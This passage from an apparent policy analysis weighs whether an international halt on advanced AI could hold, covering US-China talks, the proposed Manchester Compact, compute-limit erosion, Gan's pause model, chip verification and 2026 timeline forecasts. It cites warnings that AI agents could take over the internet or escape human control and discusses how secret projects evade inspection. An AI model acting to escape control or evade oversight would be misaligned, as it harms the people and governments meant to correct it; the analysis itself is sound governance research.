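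CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The plans became a little more specific in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

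Neither step limits what anyone may build, so neither tests whether the two countries would give up an advantage. But both require so little that governments that distrust each other could take them, and a record of prompt and honest warnings would be a reason to try harder steps. When Bessent first proposed the alerts in September, he said that the two leading AI powers should move from opacity towards transparency, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. These steps are a start on cooperative development, but a moratorium would require both governments to change their policies much more.

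### Other governments

Many smaller powers want more restraint than the United States does. During the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, as Aguirre recounts. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the French and Finnish presidents asked for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

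Britain has proposed the most definite next step. It will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
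- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government is seeking international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

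The compact is a form of cooperative development, and most of it would be useful whether alignment is easy or hard. But at difficulty levels 8 to 10, developers could not meet its opening guardrail for transformative AI with present methods, and they might not be able to tell that they had failed. Strict enforcement would then require governments to stop development, but the guardrail would restrict very little if they accepted developers' assurances. Xi also told Trump in September that the two powers had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026), but governments can easily agree on such a principle when nobody has defined what would violate it.

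Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the cooperation of the United States and China. Other countries have some influence over them because AI companies want to sell abroad. Aguirre proposes that every country exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements, and also wants a halt to AI that improves itself. A large group of countries could use such exclusions to make a company's rules on testing or disclosure stricter, but they would have less power over a system developed only for the company's own use or for its government. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thinks a slowdown might be harder to agree on than Cold War limits on nuclear weapons were.

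### What the public supports

Polls often suggest that Americans want more caution than their government does, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The most relevant result in Roussel and colleagues' review is from an October 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

A supporter of an early moratorium could agree with that statement, but so could someone who wants to continue now and stop later, or who thinks companies should have to prove that each new model is safe. It leaves out limits on weaker AI, a twenty-year duration, and what to do if China continues. It also includes an attractive condition for lifting the ban, with no indication that the condition may be impossible to meet. The result is good evidence that most Americans don't want companies to take risks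 with superintelligence, but only weak evidence that they would accept the drawbacks of a halt lasting decades.

Roussel and colleagues also cite polls from 2023 in which about 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause, 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it could cause human extinction. These answers are from the year most people first heard of ChatGPT, and a six-month pause is a small step compared with a moratorium. The lower figure for extinction suggests many people supported a pause for other reasons.

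Those other reasons were prominent in the American election campaign of 2026. Superville and Tang report that voters from both parties were worried about farmland, water and electricity bills as companies built data centres across the country. Many communities tried to block the data centres, and politicians from both parties distanced themselves from the projects. Local opposition could slow American companies without a treaty, but it would not slow their foreign competitors. A company can also satisfy a town by paying for the electricity it uses. Campaigners for a moratorium may gain allies from this opposition, but these allies could leave once their bills stopped rising.

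### What a long timeline changes

Governments that have decades can begin with small promises and make larger ones as trust grows, as in Scher and colleagues' gradual route to a treaty. If one side cheats early, the other loses little and can respond in kind. Roussel and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because each state chooses only once.

Trust built through years of cooperation is least reliable when superintelligence is close. A government that cheats while AI is weak has to face its partner's response for years afterwards. If it cheats just before superintelligence is built, and the system obeys it, there may be nobody left who can respond. Twenty years of good behaviour when little was at stake is therefore only modest evidence about how a government would behave when it could soon control a superintelligence. The problem is smaller if both governments believe that alignment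 is hard, because neither would then expect the system to obey it.

An early halt would also require rivals to cooperate when they have less reason to. Carlsmith's stag hunt depends on rushing endangering the country that does it as well as its rival. If AI is still decades from being dangerous in this way, a country that improves it gains wealth and military power without much risk of extinction. Each side then benefits from continuing whether or not the other stops, as in an ordinary arms race. Roussel and colleagues count only the prize for superintelligence, although they mention a model by the research organisation RAND that includes the returns countries earn along the way. When superintelligence is far off, those returns are probably most of what governments care about. Rivals may therefore be more willing to stop at level 8 difficulty in year twenty-five than in year one, if they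 recognise the danger by then.

Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes restraint easier in the model, and a distant technology is usually more uncertain. A government that doesn't know who will be ahead in 2046 may also prefer rules that treat both sides equally. But more countries could have the chips and skills to compete by then, so an agreement between the United States and China might no longer be enough.

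Fear that the danger is near has driven much of the recent activity. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of an approaching "tipping point". Leaders who expected the danger in 2050 would find it much easier to leave the problem to their successors. Even in 2026, when forecasters expected advanced AI soon, Garekar judged that significant legislation or global cooperation was unlikely until a major incident occurred.

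Those successors will have their own views. The United States will hold five presidential elections in the next twenty years, and Xi, who is 73, is unlikely to still be in power by then. Suppose there is a 15% chance in each presidential term that both governments are willing to make a serious agreement. If the terms are independent, the chance of at least one such term in the next five is about 56%. Supporters of a halt who fail with one president can try again with the next, but each new president may also abandon what the last one signed, as Trump did with Biden's order. Cooperative rules on testing and reporting are more likely than a halt to survive such a change, because they are easier to keep and companies will already have built their procedures around them.

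## How long a halt could last and how it would end

When governments agree to halt AI development, the halt becomes harder to maintain every year, because researchers find cheaper ways to train models, chips improve, and the leaders who signed the agreement leave office.

### Why a compute limit weakens

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years. The 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored could then train it in a week. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate of improvement, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in a week after a little over eight years.

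Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, but many newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, although results for individual model families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the hundredfold drop would take two years.

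The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute anyone has needed to reach a given level of capability. The median result was that this compute fell sixteenfold a year, and the weighted average was sixtyfold. These figures may overstate what a secret project could do during a halt, because developers who are catching up can often learn from the outputs of stronger models. All these estimates rest on few data points, and Epoch AI warns that changing one statistical assumption could alter some of them nearly tenfold.

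### What limits on research would change

A compute limit should also slow the improvement of algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from scaling up and would fade once scaling stopped. But the experiments were small, and the result for large models depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

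*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model. If compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. The model assumes that AI does not take over AI research, which is doubtful for a halt that starts late.

Peter Barnett (2025) is less hopeful in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. Half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. The two findings are compatible, and a strict limit on compute would probably prevent some of the rare big advances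 while letting many small ones through.

Most of the small ones would also need far less than the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts to require permission, so only a ban on the research itself could stop them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that such a ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative.

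Progress would probably fall by less than effort does, because the researchers who stopped would have duplicated some of each other's work. If progress falls with the square root of effort, cutting effort to 10% slows progress to about a third of its former speed, and cutting it to 1% slows progress to a tenth. The table shows how long it would then take for a result that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to need only 10²²:

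| Yearly fall in compute needed before the halt | No limits on research | Progress at a third of its speed | Progress at a tenth of its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 20 years | 66 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 13 years | 42 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 6 years | 20 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 3.5 years | 12 years |

A fixed compute limit could last twenty years, but only if the ban on research works very well or algorithms were improving slowly to begin with. Negotiators could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

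Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could come with little warning. People could also use the models they already have to write better training data for new ones. And if AI can do AI research, copies of it could replace the people who had stopped, and the threat of prison would not deter those copies.

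Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, but he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for a few years, perhaps longer. He adds that the surveillance needed to rule out every secret project would itself be frightening.

### Gan's model of a joint pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models how long two rival countries would have good reason to keep a pause. The pause starts at the Automated Coder milestone, when the leading country, at full speed, would be 18 months from AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore runs twice as fast as one that starts at the beginning.

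The other country, the follower, is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it approaches. If its own research ran at a constant speed *a*, it would close a gap *G* in

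T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When diffusion provides about four-fifths of the follower's progress, T is twice the original lead. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

Safety research meanwhile builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the danger at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

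State hazard comes from keeping existing models in use, so it continues during a pause. Step hazard comes from training stronger models, which may behave unexpectedly, so it stops when training stops. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts both to about 36% of what they would have been.

With these assumptions, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A joint pause of 12 months lowers that to 27%, and one of 24 months to 7%. But these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the risk is still 79% after a 24-month pause. This second case fits hard alignment better, because a country that can't control its own AI can hardly use it to contain another country's. Safety knowledge may also grow less steadily at difficulty levels 8 to 10 than assumed here.

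### When cheating starts to pay

The leader's response window is the time it has to discover that the follower is secretly advancing and restart its own development before the follower catches up. While both countries comply with the pause, their AI does not improve but their compute grows, so a follower that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up.

Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to remove the temptation, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time:

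| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monthly chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3.2% |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 4.5% |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 6.7% |

In Gan's model, each government gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend at most that much on monitoring. At the assumed price, this pays for about a 5.6% chance each month of discovering cheating. The agreement therefore remains worthwhile until month 18.9. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a country that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart, and the model no longer applies.

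Other changes shorten the agreement. If the leader takes two months to restart after discovering a secret advance, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the monitoring cost doubles, or the follower has as much compute as the leader, the agreement is not worthwhile even at the start.

The numbers are illustrative, and the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan took the speed of development and the risks partly from AI Futures Project's worked example, and says that no evidence guides the values the governments place on survival and control. The more reliable result is that the visible gap between two countries can stay the same while the time to respond shrinks. Even a pause that deters cheating on these terms is far from secure, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

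Fear of AI may stop a government from cheating, but it may also stop a government from restarting its own programme when another cheats. With Gan's other values unchanged, a government has no reason to cheat if it thinks a secret advance carries more than a 34% chance of catastrophe. But when Gan uses the 80% risk of the race itself, the leader's threat to restart isn't credible for the first six months. The pause is therefore in most danger when one government is frightened and the other isn't. In that case, sanctions or sabotage, which MIRI's draft allows, would be more credible threats than joining the race.

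### Pauses of five and twenty years

Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times the duration in Gan's main result. If the two countries are evenly matched and a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, Gan's formula implies that after five years the response window would be about 16 days. No inspection system is likely to work that fast. A five-year pause that begins when AI is already close to dangerous therefore has to stop compute from growing, or keep new chips where neither side can secretly use them, as Plan A intends.

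A pause that starts decades before the danger could be more stable, because a country that cheated would still have a long way to go. Suppose evenly matched rivals are 20 years of full-speed progress from anything decisive. Replacing 12 months with 20 years in the same formula gives an agreement that is worthwhile for about 21 years. This calculation goes well beyond the conditions Gan studied and omits the ordinary wealth and military power a country would gain by cheating. But it suggests that an early halt would be less fragile than Gan's dates imply, at least until the last year or so.

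### What inspectors can check

Verification works best for large data centres that their owners have declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and electricity meters show when a site draws a lot of power. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to evade detection. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

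The methods that a treaty most needs are the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations and cannot be secretly altered. Ansari argues that the meters don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Ansari also cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters and four more years to put them into enough chips. An agreement that depended on them could not start for about five to eight years. Until then, inspectors would need regular access to the buildings.

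Research is harder to check than chips. Scher lists 28 possible methods, some of which governments could start using quickly, such as interviews, intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers. AI could also screen companies' code for banned research without showing the code to foreign inspectors, although somebody would have to make sure the AI was reliable. Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Nobody has a dependable way of finding every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and one such cluster is enough for many useful experiments.

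A secret discovery is harder to hide once a project uses it in a big training run, because the project would have to build a large hidden site or use a monitored one, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. Verification therefore protects better against large training runs than against new ideas, and it weakens as new ideas make large runs unnecessary.

A right to inspect is also of little use if nobody exercises it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

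Inspectors' task would be even harder if a halt began after someone had trained a dangerous model. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A government that deleted every copy might have no way to prove it to its rivals. Training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms are making models about three times cheaper to run each year, so the number of places where someone could use a stolen copy would keep growing.

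### Restarting on purpose

Ideally, a halt ends because the parties agree that development can continue safely. Carlsmith thinks this would be harder to arrange between countries than within one, where a regulator can study a company's safety case without telling competitors how the system works. An international body would need staff whom rival governments trusted, and the United States might assume that anything it showed them would soon reach China. The information shared for each approval could then help secret projects elsewhere and shorten the time the rest of the agreement could hold.

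The parties could share their methods openly, but the leading country would lose much of its advantage. They could also set a restart date in advance, which would remove the need to agree on a safety case and reduce the reward for cheating near the end. But if alignment is hard and research has gone badly by then, the parties would have to choose between restarting dangerously and extending an agreement they had designed to expire.

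### Collapse and overhang

A halt can also end because a government leaves the agreement or an inspector finds a secret programme. Developers would then restart with better chips and perhaps years of unused ideas. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that AI Futures Project has warned that unused compute could make the takeoff very fast once an international agreement ended.

An overhang can also cancel most of the delay that a halt was supposed to provide. Matthew Barnett, who is not the Peter Barnett at MIRI, writes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Suppose that transformative AI is 20 years away at full speed, that compute doubles every two years, and that research speed again rises with its square root. A ten-year halt that lets chips improve and accumulate would then have these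 effects:

| When the ten-year halt starts | Delay to transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Now | About 9 months |
| Year 10 | About 3.5 years |
| Year 19 | Just over 9 years |

The early halt causes so little delay because it skips the years when chips are slowest, and developers quickly make up the lost work with the faster chips available afterward. A halt that also froze the supply and quality of chips would cause the full ten years of delay whenever it started. In practice, chipmakers would invest less if their customers could not train new models, so the real delay would be somewhere in between. Still, the example shows that an early halt causes much less delay than its length suggests unless it also covers chips.

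A fast restart isn't always more dangerous in the models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a pause during which researchers learn nothing about safety. The developer restarts with more compute and so spends less time at the most dangerous levels of capability, which can reduce risk by more than the pause added. In that model, the pause lowers total risk if it begins before about month 13 of the takeoff and raises it if it begins later.

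This argument holds only if each increase in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. That is unlikely if alignment is hard, because people need time to study one model before they train the next. The argument is a reason not to treat every overhang as a disaster, but a weak reason to accept one deliberately.

### A halt that binds only careful developers

A halt may formally stay in force but stop covering the developers who matter most, if careful companies obey the law while a secret project or a country outside the agreement continues. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith uses, a project with 10% of a paused leading developer's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

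Gan also models a country that slows down alone. If the leader stops for 12 months but continues its safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, provided the first country to finish ends the danger. If the follower's development remains dangerous afterwards, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%.

Some partial limits make catastrophe more likely. In Gan's model, the monthly risk ceiling that AI Futures Project proposed makes the leader safer but raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97% when a rival is racing. The rule that companies must wait before using new models for research raises it to 87%. Both measures slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. Reserving fixed shares of compute works better because it spreads out the delay. With 5% of compute reserved for making models more capable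 and 25% for safety, the risk is 41%.

These results depend on the follower learning about safety only half as fast as the leader, but they still give governments a good reason to treat secret violations of a halt as an emergency. A government that discovers a large secret project can try to stop it, renegotiate or restart its own programme, but continuing to restrain only the most careful developers may be the worst choice.

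### Temporary moratoria and permanent bans

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett worries that a halt might never end. He distinguishes moratoria that soon ended from those that became indefinite bans. He gives a 10–50% chance that governments will restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, so a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. Fear of a sudden jump in capability would also grow as the halt went on, giving governments another reason to extend it.

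His example of a quickly lifted moratorium is the one on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments. At the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, scientists agreed on precautions, with stricter containment for experiments they expected to be more dangerous. American government guidelines followed in 1976, and researchers could then resume most of the work. The halt was short largely because scientists could name precautions that seemed sufficient and that laboratories could afford.

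Gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more infectious or deadly, had a less settled history. The American government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. In May 2025 the White House ordered a new pause. People still disagreed about the danger after the first pause ended, and a new government could reopen the question.

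Human cloning belongs to the second group. Many countries banned the cloning of babies after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and those bans remain. But few people wanted to clone a baby, and no country expected a ban to make it lose a war or fall behind economically. A ban on advanced AI would have to last despite both fears.

Germany's nuclear power policy shows how a temporary measure can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a complete phase-out. The last reactors closed in 2023. Germany could do this alone because other countries' reactors did not threaten its position, so the case is better evidence of how a government extends a ban at home than of how rivals would keep one.

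The closest precedent for a halt between rivals is the moratorium on nuclear tests. Matthew Barnett lists it among those that became permanent because a treaty followed in 1963, but the moratorium itself collapsed first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed less than three years later, in September 1961, and exploded the largest bomb in history the next month. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly easily, but left underground tests legal. This narrower ban, which was easier to check, has lasted for decades.

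These cases suggest that people lift a moratorium when they agree on precautions, and keep it when they have little to gain from the banned activity or can easily detect violations. When alignment is hard, it is difficult to agree on precautions, and the value of AI makes a ban difficult to enforce. Governments might therefore keep a ban in law long after it had stopped working. Matthew Barnett thinks that enforcing a ban for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, because training advanced AI would eventually become cheap. If alignment turns out to be impossible, people would still need an indefinite ban, and the danger would be that some developers would evade it.

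### Whether an early start makes a halt stronger

Governments could enforce a halt more easily now than in twenty years, because chips and chipmaking are still concentrated. Peter Barnett warns that nobody will know in advance when too many chips will have spread beyond inspectors' reach. He recommends acting before the evidence is clear.

Ansari recommends that governments track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it, pay for research on monitoring, and keep chipmaking concentrated. His recommendations don't include a halt, but if these measures succeeded for twenty years, a later halt would have many of the advantages of an early one. On his timetable, the measures would have to start soon, because the monitoring hardware may take about as long to arrive as chipmaking will remain concentrated.

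Peter Barnett classes the spread of chips as difficult to reverse, but algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can erase knowledge of a published method. Chip registers don't slow algorithmic progress either. After twenty more years of open research, the gap in computing power between the largest data centres and an ordinary cluster might protect people for only a few years. An early ban on frontier research could preserve a larger margin, which is the best technical argument for starting decades ahead. But if transformative AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, officials in 2027 will not know which research to ban.

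A halt that starts early must also last longer. If there is a 5% chance each year that a halt lapses, one that starts now has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. A five-year halt that starts when it is needed has a 77% chance of lasting the full five years. An early lapse would do less immediate damage, because dangerous AI would still be years away, but it could leave governments unwilling to try again. The halt would also have gained little time if chips had kept improving.

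If the danger is decades away, starting a halt early makes it technically stronger but politically more likely to lapse before it matters. Most of the technical strength comes from controls on chips, which governments can introduce without stopping development. The stronger plan is to introduce those controls now and halt development later, leaving enough margin to start before AI can do its own research and before anyone has trained a model whose deletion inspectors could never prove.

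## Choosing when neither the timeline nor the difficulty is known

To use the advice in the 2024 table, a government would need to know how hard alignment is and how far away transformative AI is. Governments know neither, so any policy they choose relies on guesses about both.

### An objection about unequal losses

When the 2024 analysis appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium over cooperative development, because losing control of AI would be so much worse than waiting for it. The reader made an exception for people who think a halt could permanently prevent safe AI.

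A co-author replied that the entries in the analysis's table are conditional, and agreed that a model with full probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more than the table does, but disputed that a moratorium is the low-risk option. The co-author argued that if governments attempt a halt, careful developers lose their lead, and somebody else builds a misaligned system that those developers could have defended against, the outcome is as bad as any other failure of alignment. Assuming that alignment is feasible, the co-author called a half-successful moratorium "the worst of all worlds", and added that governments are less likely to adopt a moratorium than the alternatives.

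Other readers argued about whether a halt could hold. One said that AI chips would be harder to control than pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that governments restrict because people can make methamphetamine from it, but that the same kinds of methods should work. Another replied that society can survive some pseudoephedrine getting through, as it always does, but a single lapse with AI might kill most people. The answer was that one lapse is fatal only if a few chips are enough to build superintelligence, and that this would become possible many years after a multi-billion-dollar project could first build it.

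### A rule for the choice

A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, shows where the two sides differ. Let *q* be the chance that alignment is hard and *s* the chance that a halt holds. *G* is the gain from a successful halt if alignment is hard, *L* the loss from one if it isn't, and *F* the loss from a halt that fails. Halting is better if

sqG > s(1 − q)L + (1 − s)F

Suppose that *q* is 0.5, *G* is 40, *L* is 5 and *F* is 10. A halt that holds gains 20 on average from the cases where alignment is hard and loses 2.5 from the others, for a net gain of 17.5. A halt that fails loses 10. Governments should therefore halt if *s* is more than about 0.36. The next table changes one value at a time:

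| Value changed | Lower value | *s* must exceed | Higher value | *s* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is hard (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Gain if alignment is hard (*G*) | 20 | 0.57 | 100 | 0.17 |
| Loss if it is not (*L*) | 1 | 0.34 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Loss from a failed halt (*F*) | 2 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.70 |

The reader and the author mostly disagree about *F*, the harm from a failed halt. If a failed halt does no harm, governments should try one whenever *q* is above 11%, however likely it is to collapse. If a failed halt is as bad as misalignment, as the author suggests, *F* is 40 and the halt needs a 70% chance of holding. When *q* is below 11%, even a halt that is certain to hold isn't worthwhile on these figures.

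But the author's reply applies only where alignment is feasible. If alignment is hard, the careful developers' lead would not have protected anyone, so a failed halt loses much less. Counting *F* only in the half of cases where alignment isn't hard lowers the requirement from 70% to 53% if *F* is 40, and from 36% to 22% if *F* is 10. The more likely a government thinks it is that alignment is hard, the less it has to fear from a failed halt. However, a failed halt could still leave people unwilling to support another.

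The rule compares halting now with not halting at all, which is roughly the choice on a short timeline. On a long timeline, governments can also wait. If they would still have an 80% chance of being able to halt in time, halting now gains only the remaining fifth of *G*, or 8 instead of 40. With the other values unchanged, a halt now would need an 87% chance of holding.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

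Several prominent forecasters brought forward their dates for advanced AI in November 2026, largely because of a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and employees. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, explains that METR combined the models' results on many tests into one score. The score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was causing about 80% of the speedup.

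That would mean AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to transformative AI, will arrive before 2028. Their methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for an earlier milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers.

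This is a lot to conclude from the scores of one company's models. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and at 1.1 there is hardly anything to explain. The 80% is a guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence.

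Others moved in the same direction, though not always as far. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The same article describes how Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Martin and colleagues listed in 2024 as a supporter of cooperative development, has changed his mind. Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

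METR's measurements of task length also point to short timelines. They record how long a skilled person needs for the longest tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumed that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. By November, METR's estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, models could complete tasks that take a person a working month in about ten months, and tasks that take a working year in the autumn of 2028. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite length would.

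Broader surveys give much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

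*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, but that different wordings of the question produced very different dates. Answers also vary with where researchers work. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff can see unreleased models, but they may also have joined because they already expected fast progress.

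Researchers can favour caution without agreeing on when advanced AI will arrive. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### How far to trust the later dates

People who forecast later dates for advanced AI have recently underestimated AI progress, often by a wide margin. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. Todd was more optimistic than most, but forecast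 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026.

The expert panel's forecast was also nearly reached early. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

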